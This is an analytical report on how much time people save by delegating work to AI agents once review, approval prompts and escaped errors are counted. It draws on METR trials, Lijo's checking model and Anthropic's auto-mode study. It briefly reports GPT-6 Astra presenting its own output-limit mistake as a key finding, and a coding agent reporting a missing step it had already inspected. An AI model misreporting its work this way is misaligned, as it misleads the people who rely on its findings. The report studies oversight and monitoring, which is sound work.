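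The rates are far lower for other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for the best agent, Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. GPT-5.5 scores 6.3%. To save time, the agent and the review together must take less than *w* × 60 minutes for each hour the job would take by hand. For GPT-5.5, that allows 51 minutes on GDPval's tasks and less than four on the freelance projects. That may still be enough for some projects, such as logos, because a client can reject a bad one at a glance.

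The lowest rate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that gave agents its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for human work on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. A later test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included newer versions of both models, and again none met the standard. This is partly because of how Epoch selected the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

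The formula implies that delegating always wastes time if no output passes, because it assumes that the user throws rejected outputs away. People often repair them instead. If repairs take *F* minutes, the expected time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*F*. With GDPval's times and an acceptance rate of zero, delegating still saves time if repairs take less than about 290 minutes, or 72% of the time the task takes by hand. An output that meets 65% of the criteria might well be repairable in that time.

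Whether review cancels the time an agent saves depends on what is wrong with the agent's work. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Changing the limit takes seconds, but a reviewer has to understand the setup well enough to doubt the finding, and then rerun the experiment.

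### The cost of approving each action

So far, the user has reviewed only the finished work. Approving each action along the way takes additional time. If the agent asks for approval *k* times, and each request takes *c* minutes to read, answer and recover from, the expected time becomes *M* + *R* + *kc* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A task takes an hour by hand. The agent needs five minutes, the final review takes ten, and 80% of results pass, so the average is 27 minutes and the user saves 33. Now the agent also asks for approval 40 times:

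| Time lost per request | Total for 40 requests | Expected minutes | Saved compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | 0 | 27 | 33 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 47 | 13 |
| 50 seconds | 33 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 67 | −7 |

A user could easily spend fifty seconds breaking off from an email, working out what a command does and finding their place again. The requests might recover some of this time by letting the user stop a bad action early, which would raise the acceptance rate. But if each request took a minute, even a perfect acceptance rate would leave a net saving of only five minutes. Users can spend less time on requests by answering without reading them, but this removes most of the benefit.

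### Measured time in software development

Two trials by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how long people took with and without AI. Willison describes the first in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers each worked on about 15 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

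Review accounted for only part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, but reviewing and cleaning took only about 9% of their time. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning. Even if the developers had skipped that work, they would still have been slower with AI.

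METR lists several likely causes of the slowdown. The developers were over-optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years, and the projects were large and depended on unwritten knowledge. Willison suspects that unfamiliar tools played a part, since 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them worked with. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools. Rush doubts that any single factor explains the result.

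The first trial used AI tools from early 2025. That August, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

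The true gains are probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

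### Why review has no clear end

In the formula, *R* is a fixed number, but a reviewer has to choose when to stop. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why this is difficult in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association. Writers generally know when a report is finished, or at least good enough, but reviewers don't know whether it contains a mistake, where it might be or what it would look like. After 20 minutes of finding nothing, they still can't tell whether to stop or keep looking.

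When users find a mistake, they have to correct it and check again. Suppose a full review takes 30 minutes and half of all reviews lead to a correction and another full review. The user will do two reviews on average, which takes an hour, plus the time spent on corrections. Feigh cites research showing that people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found when the fix takes more work, so some users avoid further reviews by leaving known mistakes in place.

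Reviewers are also at a disadvantage because they didn't do the work themselves. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced better than what they only read. An employee reviewing an agent's budget has to work out which figures were guesses, which they might have remembered if they had compiled it. This disadvantage probably grows with the length of the task, and it is greatest when the agent does something the user could not have done alone.

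Feigh's account fits what is known about supervising older kinds of automation, but it is an argument built from many separate studies, few of which involved agents. It also describes METR's first trial as finding that work slowed when it included a verification step. But METR varied only whether developers could use AI, so the trial did not isolate the effect of checking.

### How many hours people say they spend

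Four companies that sell software to businesses have surveyed workers about the time they spend supervising AI. People Matters' *Botsitting and botshitting* reports Glean's results, and Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports those of Foxit, Sage and Workday.

| Company and product | Who answered | Time saved | Time spent supervising or correcting |
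|---|---|---|---|
| Glean, workplace AI | 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia | About 11 hours a week, among those who say AI makes them more productive | 6.4 hours a week |
| Foxit, document software | Executives | 4 h 36 min a week | 4 h 20 min a week |
| Foxit | Other users | 3 h 36 min a week | 3 h 50 min a week |
| Sage, accounting software | Finance professionals | Not given | 15 hours a week or more, for 48% of them |
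| Workday, HR and finance software | Employees | Not given | 37% of the time saved |

The companies measured different things. Glean's 6.4 hours a week includes 2.3 hours spent giving the AI context, as well as time spent checking and correcting its output. Sage asked about "verification activities", which took up much of finance staff's week before AI existed, and this may be why its figure is so much higher. It is also unclear whether people subtracted checking time when they estimated what they saved. Glean's respondents save 11 hours a week if they did, but only 4.6 if they didn't.

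METR's first trial gives a stronger reason for caution, because its developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time even on tasks they had just done. Their errors were far larger than the effects Foxit found, a gain of 16 minutes a week for executives and a loss of 14 for other users. The surveys are better evidence that many people notice the work of checking. In a survey of 11,749 employees by the consultancy BCG, 52% said they now spend more time reviewing and correcting AI output. Employment Hero, which sells HR software, found that 63% of employees think the need to check AI has created extra work.

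Reported hours can also understate how much checking the work needs. In Glean's survey, 69% of AI users admitted that they had at least once shared AI-assisted work they had not properly verified, did not fully understand or could not defend. Skipping the check saves the sender time, but a colleague may then have to do it. Accounting Today cites research by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of 1,150 US employees said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked good but had little substance. A team can therefore lose time overall even when each agent user's report of saving time is accurate.

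### Fatigue from supervising

Checking may also get harder the longer someone does it. Glean's respondents named debugging AI output as the most exhausting part of supervising it. Every additional 10% of their time spent giving the AI context was associated with a 25% higher likelihood of reporting exhaustion. Supplying context may not be the cause, because workers whose AI tools keep failing may both have to explain more and feel more worn down. Respondents said that 36% of their sessions failed completely.

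Feigh suggests that checking is a strain partly because it lacks visible progress. Unlike an hour of writing, which produces pages, an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. When a system usually performs well, people can start to see checking as unproductive and gradually become less vigilant.

In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang (2026) worry that expert reviewers who have had enough might resign and be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work faster. This is a prediction, but it shows a problem with judging delegation by time alone. A tired expert who skims and a junior who approves quickly both reduce *R*, so the formula counts both as improvements.

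## How much checking is worth doing?

A user who skims an agent's work saves time now, but any error they miss may take someone more time to deal with later. The user has to weigh one against the other to decide how long to check.

### The price of an escaped error

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI's draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves time overall only if the two wrong figures take less than 28 minutes to fix later.

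Lijo's *break-even defect cost* quantifies this trade-off by dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with, and loses time if it takes longer. The calculation uses only times and error counts for finished work done with and without the tool, so it doesn't require a theory of how people check.

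Lijo calculates when GPT-4 was worth using in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, so they saved 6.8 minutes per task but gave 13.9 more wrong answers per hundred. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes to correct. Consultants who had also seen an overview of prompting were even faster but more often wrong, and for them the threshold was 47 minutes. A client who acted on bad advice would probably lose far more than that.

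### When to stop checking

The break-even figure shows whether a way of working pays, but not how long to check. For that, Lijo borrows a model from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) used a similar model to balance the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. Lijo's version has four quantities:

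- *q*, the share of drafts that contain an error
- *κ*, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there
- *R*, the minutes it takes to repair an error once found (the previous section used *R* for review time)
- *c*, the minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever spends them

If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*). This assumes that each minute of checking is as likely to succeed as the one before. When *κ* is 5, a user finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within 15.

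It makes sense to keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute. After *V* minutes, a share *q* exp(−*V*/*κ*) of drafts still contain an error that the user has not found. Another minute finds about 1/*κ* of those errors, and each one found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The saving from one more minute is therefore about:

*q* exp(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*)/*κ*

Before any checking, *V* is zero, and this is more than one minute only if *q* is above a threshold:

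*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

Below the threshold, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the user should stop when the saving has fallen to exactly one minute, which happens at:

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the user should check each draft for about 12 minutes. The table gives the results for other error rates.

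| Drafts with an error | Best checking time (minutes) | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the user spends 17 fewer minutes checking each draft. Just as many errors get through, though, because the user always checks until only 0.85% of drafts still have an unfound error. Fewer errors get through only once the agent's own error rate falls below 0.85% and the user no longer checks at all.

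Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality in this example. If *κ* falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%, and the best checking time for a 10% error rate falls to about eight minutes. Lijo therefore predicts that tests, sources and other checking aids will reduce the number of errors that get past review, while more accurate agents will mainly save time. Nobody has tested this prediction. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, a tool can pay for itself even with full review in tasks such as extracting fields from documents, but not in work that depends heavily on judgement.

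### The cost of misjudging the error rate

Users rarely know the error rate, so they have to act on a belief about it. Suppose a user thinks it is *m* times lower than it is. They check for *κ* ln *m* fewer minutes, and *m* times as many errors escape. The extra escapes amount to (*m* − 1)*q*† per task, and each costs *c* − *R* minutes more than catching the error would have. Because *q*† is *κ*/(*c* − *R*), the extra escapes cost (*m* − 1)*κ* minutes. After subtracting the checking time saved, the loss per task is:

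*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

The same formula works for a user who trusts too little, with *m* below one. The table shows the results when the true error rate is 10%.

| What the user believes | Minutes checking | Drafts that go out with an error | Total expected minutes, including later costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (trusts ten times too much) | 0.8 | 8.5% | 51.8 | 33.5 |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 0 |
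| 100% (trusts ten times too little) | 23.9 | 0.085% | 25.4 | 7.0 |

The over-trusting user spends about 12 minutes less per task than the user with the correct belief. A manager who timed only the work would think the over-trusting user was the most productive of the three, because the losses come later and often fall on someone else.

A user who estimates the agent's error rate to within a factor of two loses very little time. Trusting the agent twice as much as it deserves adds 1.5 minutes per task, and trusting it half as much as it deserves adds one minute.

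The 33-minute loss applies only when the true error rate is above 8.5%, which is ten times the threshold. At a true rate of 5%, a user who trusts ten times too much doesn't check at all and loses about 16 minutes. The seven-minute loss from trusting too little applies to any error rate from just above 0.85% up to the 10% in the table, where the user already expects every draft to be wrong.

When the error rate is below the threshold, trusting the agent too little is the worse mistake. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, the user shouldn't check its work, so trusting it too much does no harm. A user who believed the rate was 5% would spend nine minutes checking each draft, for an average net loss of more than six minutes. Lijo advises people who must misjudge a model to err towards caution, but that advice is good only when the agent is wrong often enough to need checking.

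### How much evidence justifies stopping

To stop checking, a user needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold, *q*†. Lijo's test is a run of audits, meaning checks that find any error present. If the agent's error rate were exactly *q*†, the chance of *k* clean audits in a row would be (1 − *q*†)^*k*. This falls below 5% after about 3/*q*† audits, or 352 in the example. The audits must also cover the same kind of task. By this standard, 50 correct shuttle bookings are weak evidence, because they are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%.

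Many agents that are good enough would fail the test. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. If the user finds one error, they need to audit about 560 drafts in total to reach the same confidence.

The 95% standard is also stricter than Lijo's model requires. A user who only wants to minimize expected time can stop checking when their average estimate of the error rate falls below the threshold. If they start by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, that takes 116 clean audits. The other 236 audits required by the 95% standard guard against the chance that the clean results were luck, which may be worth the effort if a bad run of errors would be ruinous.

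Ordinary checks can count towards the total, but each provides less evidence than an audit. A 12-minute check finds about 92% of errors, so the user would need 385 clean checks. Users who shorten their checks as they gain confidence also learn less from each clean result.

### What a model update does to the evidence

Each of these audits covers one version of the agent. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a hosted model without changing the address that software uses to reach it. So the user may not know that the version they audited has been replaced.

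A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open-weight models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, best predicted such failures across all tasks and updates. The models were far weaker than current agents and did not reason before answering, so the failure rates may not apply to those agents.

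*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found smaller losses when newer models judged whether documents matched a search query. After the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the model got 4.8% of the previously correct judgements wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Even a much smaller loss would matter to a user who has stopped checking, because an update that broke just 1% of previously correct results would bring the error rate back above 0.85%.

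The old version's record is still evidence about the new one, but weaker evidence than it seems. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much weaker, with safety-critical systems such as nuclear reactor protection in mind. If the old system fails at a known rate *p*, and someone has confidence *C* that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate can be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)*C*. For an agent that was wrong 0.5% of the time and a user who is 90% sure the update is no worse, that upper limit is 10.5%.

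This bound is extreme because it allows for a worse version that fails every time. But the user would have to start checking again even under much milder assumptions. If a worse version were wrong only 5% of the time, the expected error rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%, which is still above the threshold.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that users can't simply apply the old system's record to the new one, even if they are certain the new one is better. Someone who starts from their beliefs about the old system and updates them with error-free tests of the new one will be too optimistic. An update might replace frequent errors, which a few tests would reveal, with rare ones that the tests are likely to miss. Error-free tests would then be weaker evidence than they were for the old version. Users therefore need new audits after an update, though they can save some work by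 rerunning old tasks whose correct answers they already know.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions in an experiment with AI reviewers and no human participants. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts of the kind of brief the two analysts received. Each draft had nine figures and at most one error, which Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

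As predicted, reviewers checked more on average as the error rate rose, but almost always by switching from checking nothing to checking everything. When Lijo correctly told them that 2% of drafts were wrong, they looked up nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At error rates of 10% and above, they checked all nine figures in every review. The formula predicts a gradual increase, and partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

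The other prediction was that over-trust would make the work faster and worse. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no wrong figures remained. By the prompt's time estimates, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the agent's track record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

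These results show that an AI reviewer can adjust how much it checks to the costs stated in its prompt, and that an incorrect error rate can mislead it badly. They aren't evidence of how people behave, because people seldom have the costs written out for them. The experiment also could not test the claim that better agents speed up work without reducing the errors left in it, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

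In a comparable experiment by Drury and Chi (1995), *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, ten students inspected printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. They stopped after one or two complete scans, which was optimal under the researchers' model. When they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected how long they searched. People may therefore also check in complete passes, and may not adjust to the error rate as smoothly as they would under Lijo's formula. With only ten students, though, the study could easily have missed a modest adjustment.

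### Attention and errors that people cannot see

In Lijo's formula, the tenth minute of checking is as productive as the first, but people's attention tends to fall over a session. Lijo also tried two other patterns, in which errors became easier or harder to find during the search. The best checking time then no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors that escaped depended on how good the agent was. But in 12 comparisons, over-trust never made the work slower or reduced the number of errors left in it. The direction of the result therefore looks reliable, though the exact best checking time depends on how attention changes.

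More seriously, the formula assumes that a user will find any error if they look for long enough. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects, and another ten minutes of the same kind of checking might not have helped them. Suppose a user can't recognize a quarter of the agent's errors. At a 10% error rate, at least 2.5% of drafts will go out wrong however long the user checks. If the agent's error rate falls to 5%, this minimum falls to 1.25%, so a better agent does leave fewer errors in the finished work. Lijo's claim that it doesn't is more convincing for tasks such as comparing figures with a filing than for tasks where the user may not understand what is wrong.

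### More than one error

The model allows at most one error per draft, but an agent can make several in a long task, and one error can lead to another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a script in the wrong location, although it had already found the right one by searching. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the file containing that step.

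Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster by comparing two ways of predicting them in logs of coding agents. Predictions that used recent errors were better than those that used only the context and the age of the session. The same was true in a second set of 950 agent runs. This is early evidence, since the test portion of the coding logs contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. Some tasks may also be harder than others, which would produce clusters even if no error caused another.

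If errors do cluster, a user who finds one should look harder for others, and a user who stops at the first will miss more than Lijo's model implies. Yan and colleagues modelled a supervisor who decides when to take over, how much to check and when to hand control back. In simulations, a policy that responded to recent errors did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. The simulations assumed that checking makes further errors less likely and that the supervisor notices errors promptly. The second assumption is generous, given how many errors people miss.

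### Who pays for the error

Users may know roughly how long it takes to repair an error but have little idea how much time they will lose if one escapes. By Lijo's formula, a user facing a 10% error rate should not check at all if an escaped error would lose them one hour, but should check for 12 minutes if they would lose ten hours and 24 minutes if they would lose 100. Underestimating *c* − *R* by a factor of *m* leads to the same loss as underestimating the error rate by that factor.

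The person checking may also bear only part of the loss from a missed error. Suppose a missed error means one hour of embarrassment and rework for an employee but a total loss of ten hours for their firm. At a 10% error rate, the employee has no reason to check, and the firm loses about 42 minutes per task compared with the best policy. If the employee already judges the agent's reliability correctly, telling them its error rate won't change their behavior, but making them bear more of the firm's loss might.

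*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this conflict in a broader model, where workers can also do the task by hand, whereas Lijo's user has already given it to the AI. Workers choose what is best for them, given their own costs and how good they are at finding errors, while the institution has its own costs and benefits. A very small change in a worker's ability can switch their best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it, with or without checking, because a worker who gains even slightly from delegating does best by delegating every time.

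As a result, two workers of nearly equal skill may work very differently. Huang and colleagues find that AI makes people who are good at checking more valuable to the institution, and can make others less valuable because they delegate too much. A better AI can even make some people's work worse, because they stop checking its output. This can happen even when workers are diligent and judge the AI correctly. The result is theoretical, though, and real workers' habits or professional standards may prevent such sudden changes.

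In both models, people can check for as long as it is worthwhile. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) instead assumes a fixed amount of review time and allocates most of it to the work where review improves quality most. This is closer to the situation of a manager with one reviewer and a long queue.

### When is too little checking complacency?

Researchers studying older automation had to decide what counts as good monitoring before they could call anyone complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki, who objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent means blaming them for failing to detect signals, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

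Lijo's model supports their objection. In the example, even a user who checks for the right amount of time misses an error in about one draft in 118. A fairer test of complacency compares how much a person checked with how much was worth checking.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made this comparison for people using a flight simulator in which one of several tasks was automated. Those with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, a possible sign of complacency, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The best monitoring strategy in this model was also the same however reliable the automation was, while Lijo's best checking time depends heavily on the error rate. A standard for how often to glance at an instrument may therefore be a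 poor guide to how long to spend reviewing an agent's finished work.

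## Why does approving every action catch so few mistakes?

An approval prompt lets the user stop a mistake before it happens, but only if they notice that something is wrong. When Anthropic showed 1,053 people a clearly dangerous command, about six in seven approved it.

### What a prompt asks of the user

To answer an approval prompt properly, a user has to work out what the action will do and whether the task calls for it, but most prompts give them little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual prompt in current products is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In the paper's analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them.

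Even a user who understands the command can miss the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To refuse, the user has to remember the original restriction and know where the file's contents came from.

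In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. When a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they look more closely. People may overstate how careful they are, but a third still said they had become less careful over time.

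### How approving becomes a reflex

Approval fatigue is declining attention to approval prompts as their number grows. Several older lines of research help explain it.

One explanation is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. An agent's approval prompts also look alike, and approving them nearly always turns out fine. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

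People also tend to miss things that are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported this effect in 2005 in people searching images for targets. In later experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during this normal work than when they saw the same 100 cases together.

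People probably miss rare mistakes because they become less willing to report them, even though they can still recognize them as well as before. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When the targets they were looking for were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. A user might therefore know what a dangerous command looks like and still approve one.

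The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Approval prompts may have a similar effect, because each command that runs without trouble seems to confirm that approving it was correct. But smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. All the studies also involved searching images rather than judging commands.

People also become less attentive the longer they spend on a task. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth developed a test to help the British air force select radar operators, who had to watch for occasional signals over long periods. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes sessions of more than two hours in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of research to Mackworth's finding that people detect fewer brief signals the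 longer they watch. This research is less comparable to approval prompts, because a prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it.

Prompts also interrupt other work, which gives users a reason to answer quickly. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most of the evidence that interruption leads to careless approvals comes from accounts like this one.

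### A planted dangerous command

The largest set of figures on approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

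Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a separate AI model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the automated check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

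Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation and declining vigilance would produce such a drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would account for some of the drop even if nobody's attention changed.

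People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone cannot show this. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of them. The planted command is better evidence because it shows what people do when they should refuse. If the testers approved 97% of harmless prompts, the percentage of harmless prompts they approved and the percentage of harmful ones they rejected would add up to about 111%, not far above the 100% expected from random approval.

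Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic interprets this as people examining plans more closely, which may well be true, since a plan describes the whole approach and comes up less often. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. We can't tell from the 39% how many mistakes people catch without knowing which plans contained errors.

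### Avoiding the prompts

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users also auto-approve more as they gain experience, which fits this pattern.

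Some users who turn off prompts take the precaution of running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic found that letting sandboxed commands run without asking cut the number of prompts by 84%. But auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 file mishaps in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which argues that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Because these reports cover only mishaps, they can't show how often auto-approval goes wrong.

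Anthropic responded by changing the default. It released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans.

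The automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot affect its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

This default also moves control from the user to a model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. Claude Code does let users add rules about what auto mode must never allow.

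### The time spent per catch

To see what a low catch rate means in practice, suppose for illustration that one prompt in 200 is for a dangerous command and the user spends 15 seconds on each prompt.

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Prompts per catch | Hours of approving per catch | Dangerous commands let through per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 1,176 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
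| 13.6% (average) | 1,471 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 4,000 | 16.7 | 19 |

At the average rate, a user spends about six hours approving prompts for each dangerous command they stop, and lets about six others through in that time. Answering faster reduces the time per catch but not the danger. A user who takes two seconds per prompt and catches 5% of dangerous commands spends 2.2 hours per catch, but the other 95% still run.

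A low catch rate does not by itself make approval pointless, because whether approval is worth six hours depends on how much damage the command would have done.

Approving every action is harder to justify when an automated check is available. In Anthropic's test, people caught six of the 1,053 commands that auto mode would have allowed. At that rate, a user who approves every action on top of auto mode would spend about 146 hours to catch one more command. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six commands.

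### How far the results carry over to real work

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify a new default. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and had designed auto mode to block destructive and irreversible ones. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the published results don't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

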